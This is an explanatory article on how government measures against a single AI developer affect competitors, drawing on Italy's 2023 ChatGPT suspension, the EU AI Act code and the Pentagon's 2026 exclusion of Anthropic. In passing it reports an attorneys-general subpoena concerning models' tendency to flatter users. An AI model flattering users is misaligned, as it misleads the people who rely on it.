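# How government action against one frontier AI developer affects its rivals

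## How frontier AI developers compete and what a government can do to one of them

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Only a handful exist, and they sell similar products to overlapping groups of customers. Governments have begun to act against individual developers. Italy suspended OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT in 2023. In March 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, from its systems, and in June the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two newest models. These measures did not bind competitors but still affected them, because some of the targeted company's customers needed another supplier and every other developer had to consider whether it would be next.

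A single-firm action is a measure that binds one named developer but not its competitors. A common rule binds every developer of a given kind on the same terms.

### The developers and what they sell

As of December 2026, three American companies sell the strongest publicly available models: OpenAI, with ChatGPT and its GPT models; Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees; and Google, with Gemini. Meta and xAI train models near that level. xAI, which makes Grok, is now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. A group of mostly Chinese developers, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, is further behind. They publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's continued consent. The research institute Epoch AI puts open models only about four months behind closed ones, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

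These companies sell individuals and offices monthly subscriptions to a chatbot or a coding tool. They also let software developers connect their programs to the model, to send it text and get text back, and charge them by the token, a chunk of text a little shorter than a word. The mix differs from firm to firm. OpenAI said in late 2024 that most of its revenue came from ChatGPT subscriptions, according to Silicon UK's *Anthropic 'Reaches $3bn' AI Revenue Rate, Spurred By Business*. Anthropic's revenue comes mainly from business use. Of its nearly $4.6 billion in revenue in 2025, about $3.8 billion came from customers who paid by use and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

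Government contracts bring in much less. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in 2025, according to Liberal.gr's *Η Anthropic προσπαθεί να φτάσει την OpenAI ενώ συγκρούεται με την κυβέρνηση*. But the company told investors before its stock-market listing in November 2026 that government agencies account for less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*.

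The same measure would hurt some of these firms more than others. Google and Meta could use advertising revenue to cover a bad quarter, whereas Anthropic earns nearly all its revenue from AI. Some of the firms also do business with one another. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025 through their cloud marketplaces, and Reuters calculated that they kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both own stakes in Anthropic, rent it computing power and compete with it. If a government restricts Claude, Google may therefore gain Gemini customers but lose fees from reselling Claude.

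### Why a few weeks can count

The lead in this market changes hands quickly. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracked usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models from one account. The top model usually kept its place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025. None of the ten most popular models of December 2025 existed in February of that year. Those ten had about 30% of all usage in September and about 60% in December. The abstract of the 2026 journal version, which Taylor (2026) reproduces in *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, also reports frequent turnover at the top.

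Revenue comes mostly from the newest models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, Yeni Şafak reported, citing the company's prospectus. Buyers also decide quickly whether to use a new model. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, studied three launches and found that usage of a new model jumps and then steadies within a few weeks.

A measure imposed in the weeks after a model's launch costs the developer more than the same measure a year later. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 affected Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days after their launch, as Dagens PS's *AI-jättarnas mörkaste vecka* pointed out, and the department lifted it on 30 June. If a model earns most of its money in about six months, those eighteen days were about a tenth of that period, and they came while customers were choosing a model.

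Fast adoption also helps a firm recover. Developers took up Gemini 2.5 within weeks of its release in 2025, although Google had no great reputation at the frontier. A firm that returns with a better model can expect similarly fast adoption, while a firm with a worse model loses ground even if no government acts against it. Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45% in the third quarter of 2026. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributed the drop mostly to users liking its models less than OpenAI's, and expected growth to recover with the next release.

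### Buyers with several suppliers

Many organisations already pay more than one developer. Okta, whose software handles employees' log-ins, examined sign-on records from more than 20,000 organisations and found that by June 2026 most enterprise customers used more than one AI platform. Okta has a commercial interest in this finding because it sells itself as a neutral layer between suppliers, but other data agree. EMARKETER's *OpenAI leads, Anthropic surges as enterprise AI shifts to multi-model reality* reported that 81% of surveyed chief information officers used three or more model families in testing or production, up from 68% a year earlier. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, from the venture capital firm a16z, cited a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used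 both.

A buyer like that can switch easily because the account is already open and the security review is done. On OpenRouter, a developer can name a fallback model in advance, and switching then takes no work. Contracts seldom prevent a switch. Many of Anthropic's customers have no long-term commitment and can cut their spending at any time, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). Five customers account for about a quarter of its revenue, so the decisions of a few customers could shift a lot of revenue.

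However, a firm with a second supplier may use it little. Demirer and colleagues also found, in records from Microsoft's Azure cloud, that slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, and most of the others put over 90% of their usage on one model. (Azure then sold few widely used models apart from OpenAI's, so these figures are weak evidence of how firms divide their usage among suppliers.) Price and test scores do not explain such loyalty. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens against $1.25 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a well-known coding benchmark, yet Fradkin found it the most popular model in both coding apps he examined. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, also concluded that many users will pay extra for quality or stability.

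So customers can leave easily, but most stay even when a rival is slightly cheaper. But a government order that removes the product also moves the customers who would never have left by choice.

### Measures aimed at one firm

| Measure | What the government does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or suspension | Forbids the firm to offer a product in the country, for a time or for good | Italy and ChatGPT, 2023 |
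| Exclusion from procurement | Stops buying from the firm, and may stop contractors using its products in their government work | The Pentagon exclusion of Anthropic, March 2026 |
| Export-control order | Forbids the firm to give foreigners access to a technology without a licence | The Commerce order on two Claude models, June 2026 |
| Requested delay | Asks the firm to postpone a release or to open it to a small group first | OpenAI's GPT-5.6, June 2026 |
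| Investigation | Demands documents or testimony, with a lawsuit or a fine as a possible end | State attorneys general and OpenAI, June 2026 |

A measure's formal scope can be a poor guide to its effect. The Commerce order was an export control that concerned foreign users. Anthropic could not tell them from American users in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody for eighteen days.

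An investigation, in contrast, leaves the product on sale. *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on the coalition's behalf on 12 June 2026. (PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Impact on Users Facing State AG Scrutiny* (2026) mentions only "a group" of attorneys general.) The subpoena covers advertising, user retention, health data, minors and the tendency of models to flatter their users. Florida had already sued the company that month, alleging that it knowingly released an unsafe product. No customer lost access to ChatGPT as a result. OpenAI does have to pay legal fees and spend management time on its response, and the news coverage may affect buyers' decisions.

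The same coalition had also written to OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google and xAI together, demanding safeguards for vulnerable users, but only OpenAI received the subpoena. A letter lacks the legal force of a common rule such as California's SB 53, which requires AI companies to publish information about their safety practices and to report incidents. The Federal Trade Commission's industry-wide inquiry, which NDTV Profit mentions, falls between the two, since it covers many firms but does not yet require them to change anything.

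There is a decent case for each approach. A government that acts against one firm can respond to particular facts within days, while a common rule may take years. An agency that buys software has to choose among suppliers anyway, and may have good reasons for dropping one. But if the fault lies in a technique the whole industry uses, acting against one firm sends its customers to another product with the same fault, and the public is no safer.

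A common rule gives the firms it binds no reason to hope for one another's customers. Anthropic made a version of this argument for SB 53 in September 2025, saying that without such a law, developers of increasingly powerful models would face growing incentives to cut their safety programmes in order to compete. Investor.bg's *Докато се бори с конкуренцията от OpenAI* recounts that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture the regulators and argued that the United States must deploy AI quickly or lose ground to China. Sacks denied trying to sacrifice Anthropic. The worry about capture has a basis in economics, because a rule with fixed costs burdens a small firm more than a large one, even when its wording treats them alike.

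### Seven channels to the rivals

Diversion is the most direct channel. Customers who lose a product, or fear losing it, take their work to a competitor.

Replacement contracts are a special case because a single buyer makes the choice. The Pentagon said in June 2026 that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would never again depend on one provider, according to Fortune (2026). Several rivals can share such a gain, which is also smaller than the publicity suggests. If government agencies supplied under 1% of Anthropic's revenue, they paid it less than $46 million in 2025. New contracts may be worth more than the ones they replace, but gaining only the old business would add little to a rival's revenue.

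The precedent effect is the change in rivals' behaviour that results from expecting the same measure to be applied to them. It can occur without an order or even a threat. A Munich court held in May 2026 that the AI-written answers in Google's search results are Google's own words, for which Google is liable. The judgment binds only Google, which is appealing, but any company whose chatbot answers questions about named people in Germany has reason to take it into account. Customers also generalise from action against one company. Dagens PS concluded from the Commerce order that Swedish companies that had built on ChatGPT or Claude could lose access to either at short notice. A buyer who shares that concern may spend less on all American suppliers, including those that no government has acted against.

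When the remedy is known, the precedent effect leads to copied compliance. The target has to work out what the authority will accept, and its rivals can then adopt the result with less effort. Press reports of the OpenAI subpoena listed the subjects of the inquiry, so four other companies now have a fair idea of which practices to correct. Their products may become safer, and a later investigation may find fewer problems.

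Public sympathy may help the targeted developer, because some customers may side with a company that they think the government has treated unfairly. But Anthropic warned investors that government measures could significantly harm its reputation whatever their outcome. Okta found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in enterprise accounts in March 2026, the month of the Pentagon exclusion. That timing is weak evidence of sympathy, because Anthropic's growth had begun long before. A survey by Enterprise Technology Research, summarised in SaaStr's *Who's Winning Enterprise AI Now*, had Claude rising from 21% to 48% of enterprises in the year to that March, and the researchers credited much of the rise to coding assistants.

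Foreign and open-weight suppliers can gain too, which a government that wants its own industry to lead will usually regret. Moonshot sells its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Nobody can take back a model that a customer has already downloaded, which appeals to a buyer who has just lost access to one overnight. On the developer platform Vercel, open models rose from 13% of text traffic in April 2026 to more than half in August, although Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the money spent there.

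The last channel is rivals' incentive to spend on safety. Rivals have a reason to strengthen their safeguards if they think the target lost its product because its own safeguards failed, but a reason to keep fewer restrictions if they think it suffered for holding to its own. A firm that slows down alone is already at a disadvantage. Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, and thezvi interpreted the same filing to mean that the company will pace its most advanced work only if the whole industry does.

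### The arithmetic of diversion

Economists have a standard measure of where customers go. For two products j and k, the diversion ratio is

$$D_{jk} = -\frac{\partial P_j / \partial p_k}{\partial P_k / \partial p_k}$$

where $P_j$ and $P_k$ are the shares of buyers who choose each product and $p_k$ is the price of k. *Demand estimation without outside good shares* (2026) gives it in this form. In words: raise the price of k by a tiny amount, count the buyers whom k loses, and ask what fraction of them turn up at j.

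For a government measure the useful version is simpler. A rival's gain is

$$G = S \times L \times D$$

where S is spending on the restricted product, L is the share of that spending that leaves the firm altogether, and D is the share of the departing money that goes to the rival in question.

In a hypothetical case, Firm A earns $100 million a month from its newest model, and a government orders that model off the market. Of the money that leaves Firm A, 50% goes to Firm B, 30% to Firm C and 10% to companies that host open-weight models. Customers hold back the remaining 10% while they wait. Firm B's gain depends on how good Firm A's next-best model is, because customers who accept that model stay with Firm A.

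| Firm A's fallback model | Share that leaves (L) | Firm A loses | Firm B gains | Firm C gains | Open-weight hosts gain | Unspent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Weak | 60% | 60 | 30 | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| Good | 30% | 30 | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

A good fallback cuts Firm B's gain from $50 million to $15 million, though the order and the rival's product are the same in both rows.

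The bottom row may be the realistic one for Anthropic. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by almost as much as usage of the new model rose, with little change at GPT-4o or Gemini. Claude 4 Sonnet drew its early users from Claude 3.7 in the same way. For many of these customers, the closest substitute for a Claude model was another Claude model. A ban differs from the launch of a better product, but customers who lose a three-day-old model still know how to use the one they had the week before.

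The formula measures spending at the restricted firm's prices, but a rival may charge less for the same work. Demirer and colleagues found open models about 90% cheaper than closed ones of similar measured ability, so the $10 million in the top row might bring the open-weight hosts $1 million. The formula also ignores that the two shares depend on each other. Customers who leave despite a good fallback probably need the very best model, so they will go to Firm B's flagship more often than the average customer would. The formula also doesn't account for whether Firm B has the computing capacity to serve them.

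Time probably makes the largest difference. Suppose the order lasts eighteen days and the fallback is good. Firm B collects about $9 million in that time. If a quarter of the diverted customers then stay with Firm B, it earns another $3.75 million a month, or $45 million over the next year, five times what it made during the order. When a measure is short, a rival's gain can therefore depend more on how many customers go back than on how many left.

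### Why the net effect needs measuring

Diversion and replacement contracts help rivals. The precedent effect and copied compliance cost them money, sympathy for the targeted developer takes customers from them, and open-weight suppliers may take some of the business they hoped to gain. Safety spending can help or hurt them. The net effect can't be determined from first principles, and it may differ between a suspension, where diversion is large, and an investigation, where nearly all the effect comes through expectations.

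Measuring the effects is also hard. Demirer and colleagues describe an ideal experiment that would give some users access to a model at random and withhold it from others. A sudden government order is a rough substitute, because it removes the product for reasons that have little to do with its price or that week's demand. But a before-and-after comparison works only if nothing else disturbs the market at the same time. The Commerce order falls well short of that condition because it arrived on 12 June 2026, the same day that OpenAI, the most likely destination for Anthropic's customers, received its subpoena from the state attorneys general. OpenRouter's records also leave out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly.

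## Italy's suspension of ChatGPT and the European code, 2023 to 2025

The effects of Italy's 2023 suspension of ChatGPT are easier to isolate than those of the Commerce order, because the suspension came without warning, lasted four weeks and removed one product from one country while neighbouring countries kept it. But it is limited as evidence about OpenAI's rivals, which had almost nothing on sale in Italy at the time.

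### How Italy stopped ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI took ChatGPT offline for four days after finding a flaw that had let some users see other people's chat histories and personal information. On 30 March Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded the next day by blocking Italian internet addresses. The company had 20 days to report how it had complied and risked a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales, according to *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023).

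The order rested on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The Garante saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train the model. It also objected that ChatGPT did not check its users' ages, as ITPro's *Italy's ChatGPT ban branded an "overreaction" by experts* reported. The GDPR binds every company that handles Europeans' data, but the Garante enforced it against OpenAI alone. It had some reason to start with OpenAI, which had just suffered a breach and ran by far the most popular chatbot.

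Italy's deputy prime minister, Matteo Salvini, feared that Italian companies would fall behind those in the rest of Europe. Jeremy Bertomeu, the accounting professor who led the study of Italian share prices, complained in WashU (2023) that the Garante had consulted neither the people affected nor elected officials. But the order got results within a month. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April with an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. It offered the new rights to users and non-users across Europe, so Italy's order also changed the terms in countries that had not issued one.

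The investigation continued after the service returned. In a decision dated 2 November 2024 and announced that December, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT without an adequate legal basis and for failing to inform users properly. It also ordered a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to Lewis Silkin (2025). ABC News reported that OpenAI called the decision disproportionate and said it would appeal (*Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*).

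The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision to fine OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court held that the Garante had no jurisdiction, so it never examined whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU answers mainly to the data protection authority of that country, and OpenAI had by then opened one in Ireland. The fine had been the only final GDPR penalty in Europe against a generative AI service, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

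OpenAI had no EU establishment in March 2023, as PPC Land notes, which left Italy free to act alone. Google and Meta run their European business from Dublin, so a single national authority would find it harder to do the same to them. A newcomer without a European office is more exposed, and the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025.

### What researchers measured

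Three teams of researchers treated the ban as an experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, measured programmers' output on GitHub, where developers store and share code. They later replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, also studied GitHub, over a longer period. Bertomeu and colleagues studied the stock market.

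| Study | Sample | Comparison | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first version | 8,193 GitHub users, 1,786 of them Italian | Austria and France | 27 March to 11 April 2023 |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, second version | More than 36,000 GitHub users | Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before the ban and four after |
| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 GitHub users | France and Portugal | Eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after |
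| Bertomeu and colleagues | 228 listed Italian firms | 228 similar firms in the rest of the EU and the UK | 31 March to 28 April 2023 |

All three teams compared the change in Italy with the change elsewhere over the same days, assuming that the two changes would have been the same without the ban.

The first GitHub paper found that, among users who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell by about half in the first two working days of the suspension, then recovered. This result is fragile. Only about 2.4% of these users published a release on an average day, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. The paper found no significant change in its three broader measures of activity, or among users without an affiliation.

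With the larger sample, Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect on output, though Italians closed fewer issues (the bugs and requests logged on a project). Users with newer accounts became about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days of the suspension, and project owners accepted a larger share of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT in 2023 often gave wrong answers to programming questions and that beginners could not spot them.

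Bonabi and colleagues, by contrast, found that output fell 6.4% over four weeks of the ban, and 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. Their week-by-week estimates are significant only for the first and fourth weeks. The two teams disagree about beginners, and neither could observe who had been using ChatGPT. A loss of a few percent seems the fairest estimate, and the halving reported in the first paper is not a measure of programmers' output in general.

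The effect on share prices was larger. During the ban, shares of Italian firms in the industries most exposed to generative AI, such as information and professional services, returned about 9% less than those of their foreign counterparts. Shares of smaller and younger firms returned about 7% less than those of larger and older ones. The Italian market as a whole showed no significant change.

A 9 percent fall in share prices is large for a four-week suspension of a chatbot that was four months old. Prices did not recover noticeably in the two months after ChatGPT returned, and Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors had lost confidence in these firms' long-run prospects under European privacy rules. If so, much of the loss reflects fear of further regulation. Something else may have pushed the shares down, although the researchers found no similar fall when Moody's lowered its outlook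 for Italian government debt in August 2022. They also warn that their sample leaves out private firms and that share prices do not capture the value of privacy.

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues' evidence on information processing is closer to actual use of ChatGPT. They compared financial analysts in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian companies, and found that the likelihood of issuing a forecast fell by 10.9% for the analysts in Italy. The gap between buying and selling prices for Italian shares also widened, which usually means that investors are less equally informed. The peer-reviewed version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), includes tests for machine-written text, which found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. The forecasts these analysts issued also became less accurate.

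### Substitutes, and the missing rivals

Many Italians kept using ChatGPT by getting around the block. Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on Google's index on the first working day of the ban. Use of Tor bridges, which reach blocked sites in a way firewalls struggle to detect, rose by about 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper attributes the brief fall in programmers' releases to time spent finding a way around the block. Many employers forbid tools for bypassing blocks on their networks, which may explain why programmers recovered within days while analysts kept using less AI.

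Italian users had almost no rival to switch to during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky's second paper describes Claude and Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, as still accessible at the time, but the launch dates contradict this. Bard had opened to people on a waiting list on 21 March but did not reach the EU until 13 July. Anthropic launched Claude in Europe in May 2024.

GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, remained available during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues reasoned that if Italians had moved to Copilot, the ban would have reduced output less in projects using languages Copilot supports. Output fell by 5.2% in those projects and by 8.5% in the others, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Copilot ran on OpenAI's technology, so a switch would have brought no customers to a competing lab.

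In the diversion formula, D was close to zero for every rival lab because none was selling a general chatbot to the public. The studies therefore measure what users lose when nothing replaces a product. They cannot show how much Google or Anthropic would gain from a similar order in 2026, when most large customers already pay for more than one supplier. The three teams also had no data on rivals' sales.

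### What the ban did to the other developers

The precedent effect is easier to find. By 24 April 2023 France, Spain and Germany had announced investigations of ChatGPT, and that month Europe's national data-protection authorities formed a joint task force on it. The task force's May 2024 report dealt only with OpenAI, but parts of it apply to any chatbot, such as the view that warning users about possible errors is not enough to meet the GDPR's accuracy requirement.

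Google opened Bard to the general public on 10 May 2023 but left out the EU. In June Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google under the one-stop-shop rule, said Google had not given it enough information about how Bard handled privacy, and Google postponed the European launch. Bard reached the EU nine weeks after its wider release, with more explanation for users and more control over their data. ChatGPT was available in the EU throughout the delay because OpenAI had already settled its terms with the Garante. The Irish authority might have asked the same questions without Italy's order against OpenAI, but the order made them hard to skip.

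Other developers ended up with privacy controls similar to OpenAI's. Google let Bard users turn off the saving of their conversations. In 2024, at the Irish authority's request, Meta paused a plan to train on Europeans' public posts. It went ahead in 2025 with a form for objecting. This looks like rivals copying OpenAI's compliance, but the GDPR already gave people a right to object and the Irish authority dealt with both companies directly, so it is hard to tell how much Italy's action contributed.

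### A code that only some developers signed

The EU's AI Act was meant to replace this case-by-case pressure with a common rule. Since August 2025, it has required every provider of a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks and go into many products) to document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

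The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on 10 July 2025 to show providers how to comply. Thirteen independent experts drafted its three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The Commission's list of 21 companies that signed the whole code includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but no Chinese developer.

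Meta refused to sign the code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, and must prove by other means that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright.

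Signing the code changes how a developer demonstrates compliance, but not its legal duties. The European Commission's *General FAQ* promises signatories "increased trust" and tells other developers to demonstrate compliance in some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, wrote that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* reported that the Commission had announced stricter checks on companies outside the code. Meta, which did not sign, can therefore choose its own methods but accepts a higher risk of questions from regulators. Its customers lose nothing either way, so this difference in treatment affects competition far less than the Italian ban did.

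The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the European market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Two days earlier, OpenAI had set out how its safety work follows the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026).

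The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered safety, security and outside evaluation. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a training summary nor joined informal talks with the AI Office.

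The Commission has not named the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats Meta more strictly than Google. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all signed the code, the safety requests probably reached at least one signatory, which would mean that signing does not exempt a company from questions. The criteria for the second set also suggest that talking to the AI Office matters, as well as signing. Mätzler's analysis, published on 2 December 2026, still concerns these requests and not any fine.

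The common rule may still lead to action against one developer at a time. The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), too few to examine every model closely. The safety organisation SaferAI wants it to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has already singled out X under a different EU law, the Digital Services Act, opening a formal investigation in January 2026 after manipulated sexual images linked to its Grok tool appeared on the platform.

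## The Pentagon excludes Anthropic and signs its rivals, February to May 2026

The Pentagon had three other suppliers when it excluded Anthropic in 2026, whereas Italians who lost ChatGPT in 2023 had almost no rival chatbot to use instead. The Pentagon's AI office had signed similar agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the company's lawsuit over the exclusion. But only Claude ran on the military's classified networks, where Anthropic had deployed it through partnerships with defence contractors such as the software company Palantir.

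### The dispute over "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic was negotiating to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's general AI platform. The Pentagon asked it to drop its usage policy, which lists what customers may not do with Claude, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed, except that it would not allow using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets with no human involved.

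In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to all of the military's AI suppliers. His AI strategy required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days (Defense One, 2026). The action against Anthropic was the penalty Hegseth chose for the one supplier that refused.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, defended the rule on democratic grounds. He argued that Congress sets the limits on the military and that no company should "dictate a new set of policies above and beyond what Congress has passed" (Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026)). SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reported that he also came to see Anthropic's restrictions as an irrational obstacle to the Pentagon's plans for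 armed drone swarms and for Golden Dome, President Trump's missile-defence programme. In remarks carried by The Republic, he asked who could object to a laser that shoots down drones by itself while soldiers sleep on their base.

Michael also worried about depending on one supplier. Commanders cannot easily plan missions that rely on software whose maker may object to them. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used its AI. Michael described the extent of the military's reliance on Anthropic as a shocking discovery, according to Fortune.

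Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied that the company had ever objected to a particular operation. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (the administration's name for the Defense Department), Amodei (2026) argued that surveillance law has fallen behind the technology. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a full picture of anyone's life. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was mainly that current models were not reliable enough to run them, though he accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. The Pentagon had turned down his offer of joint research on reliability. He also said that neither exception had slowed the military's use of Claude, and that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

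The Pentagon replied that the law already prohibited the uses that worried Anthropic. If that were wholly true, the Pentagon would have given up little by writing the two exceptions into the contract. But the law has gaps, including the purchase of personal data, and Senator Warren, a Democrat, wrote in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that no law prohibits the military from using lethal autonomous weapons. So the two sides were arguing about who decides when Congress has not. Michael's argument is strongest against a supplier that vetoes a lawful use on moral grounds, which is roughly what Anthropic did on surveillance. It is weaker on weapons, because a manufacturer that says its product is not reliable enough for a task usually knows more about the product than the buyer does.

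The last offers did not resolve the dispute. Michael told CBS News on 26 February that the Pentagon would acknowledge in writing the federal laws that restrict military surveillance of Americans. Anthropic said the Pentagon's new wording had made "virtually no progress" on either exception, Fortune reported.

### From a social-media post to a removal order

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Amodei until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms for Anthropic. If the company refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president compel companies to supply the national defence. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

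At 3:47 p.m. Washington time that Friday, before the deadline, Trump posted an order telling every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. At 5:14 p.m., Hegseth announced the designation and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". He also expected Anthropic to continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

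Taken literally, the ban on commercial activity would have forced Amazon, Google and Microsoft to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The government usually applies the label to companies from hostile countries, such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei (Axios, *Trump blacklists Anthropic*). Anthropic (2026) responded that Hegseth had no legal power to impose the wider ban, because the statute covers only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. Even so, the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, ended its Anthropic contract that day, and the Treasury announced the following Monday that it would stop using Claude.

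Anthropic received formal notice on the evening of 4 March, in two letters dated the day before. One invoked 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which lets the secretary exclude a supplier to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert the Pentagon's national security systems. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and notify Congress. The other letter invoked 41 U.S.C. § 4713, which gives the heads of federal agencies a similar power. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review action under the second statute, so Anthropic needed two lawsuits, which it filed on 9 March.

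The ban in the letters was much narrower than the one in Hegseth's post. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said that the designation covered only customers' use of Claude as a direct part of their Pentagon contracts, so a contractor could still use Claude for everything else. But Hegseth had not withdrawn his post, so for a time contractors had two versions of the ban to consider.

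The letters also did not explain what the risk was. In court, the government's lawyer argued that trust had broken down during negotiations and that Anthropic might tamper with future software updates to interfere with military operations, according to S&P Global. Anthropic's lawyer answered that the company could not alter Claude once it was running on government systems, and the government's lawyer did not dispute this. Hours before the letters arrived, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, according to *Anthropic vs DoW 6*. This timing also counts against the Pentagon's account, since few officials would come that close to a deal with a company they believed likely to sabotage them.

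On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products, including from nuclear weapons and missile defence systems, within 180 days. Contractors also had 180 days to stop using them on Pentagon work (CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Davies could grant exemptions, but only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", according to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026).

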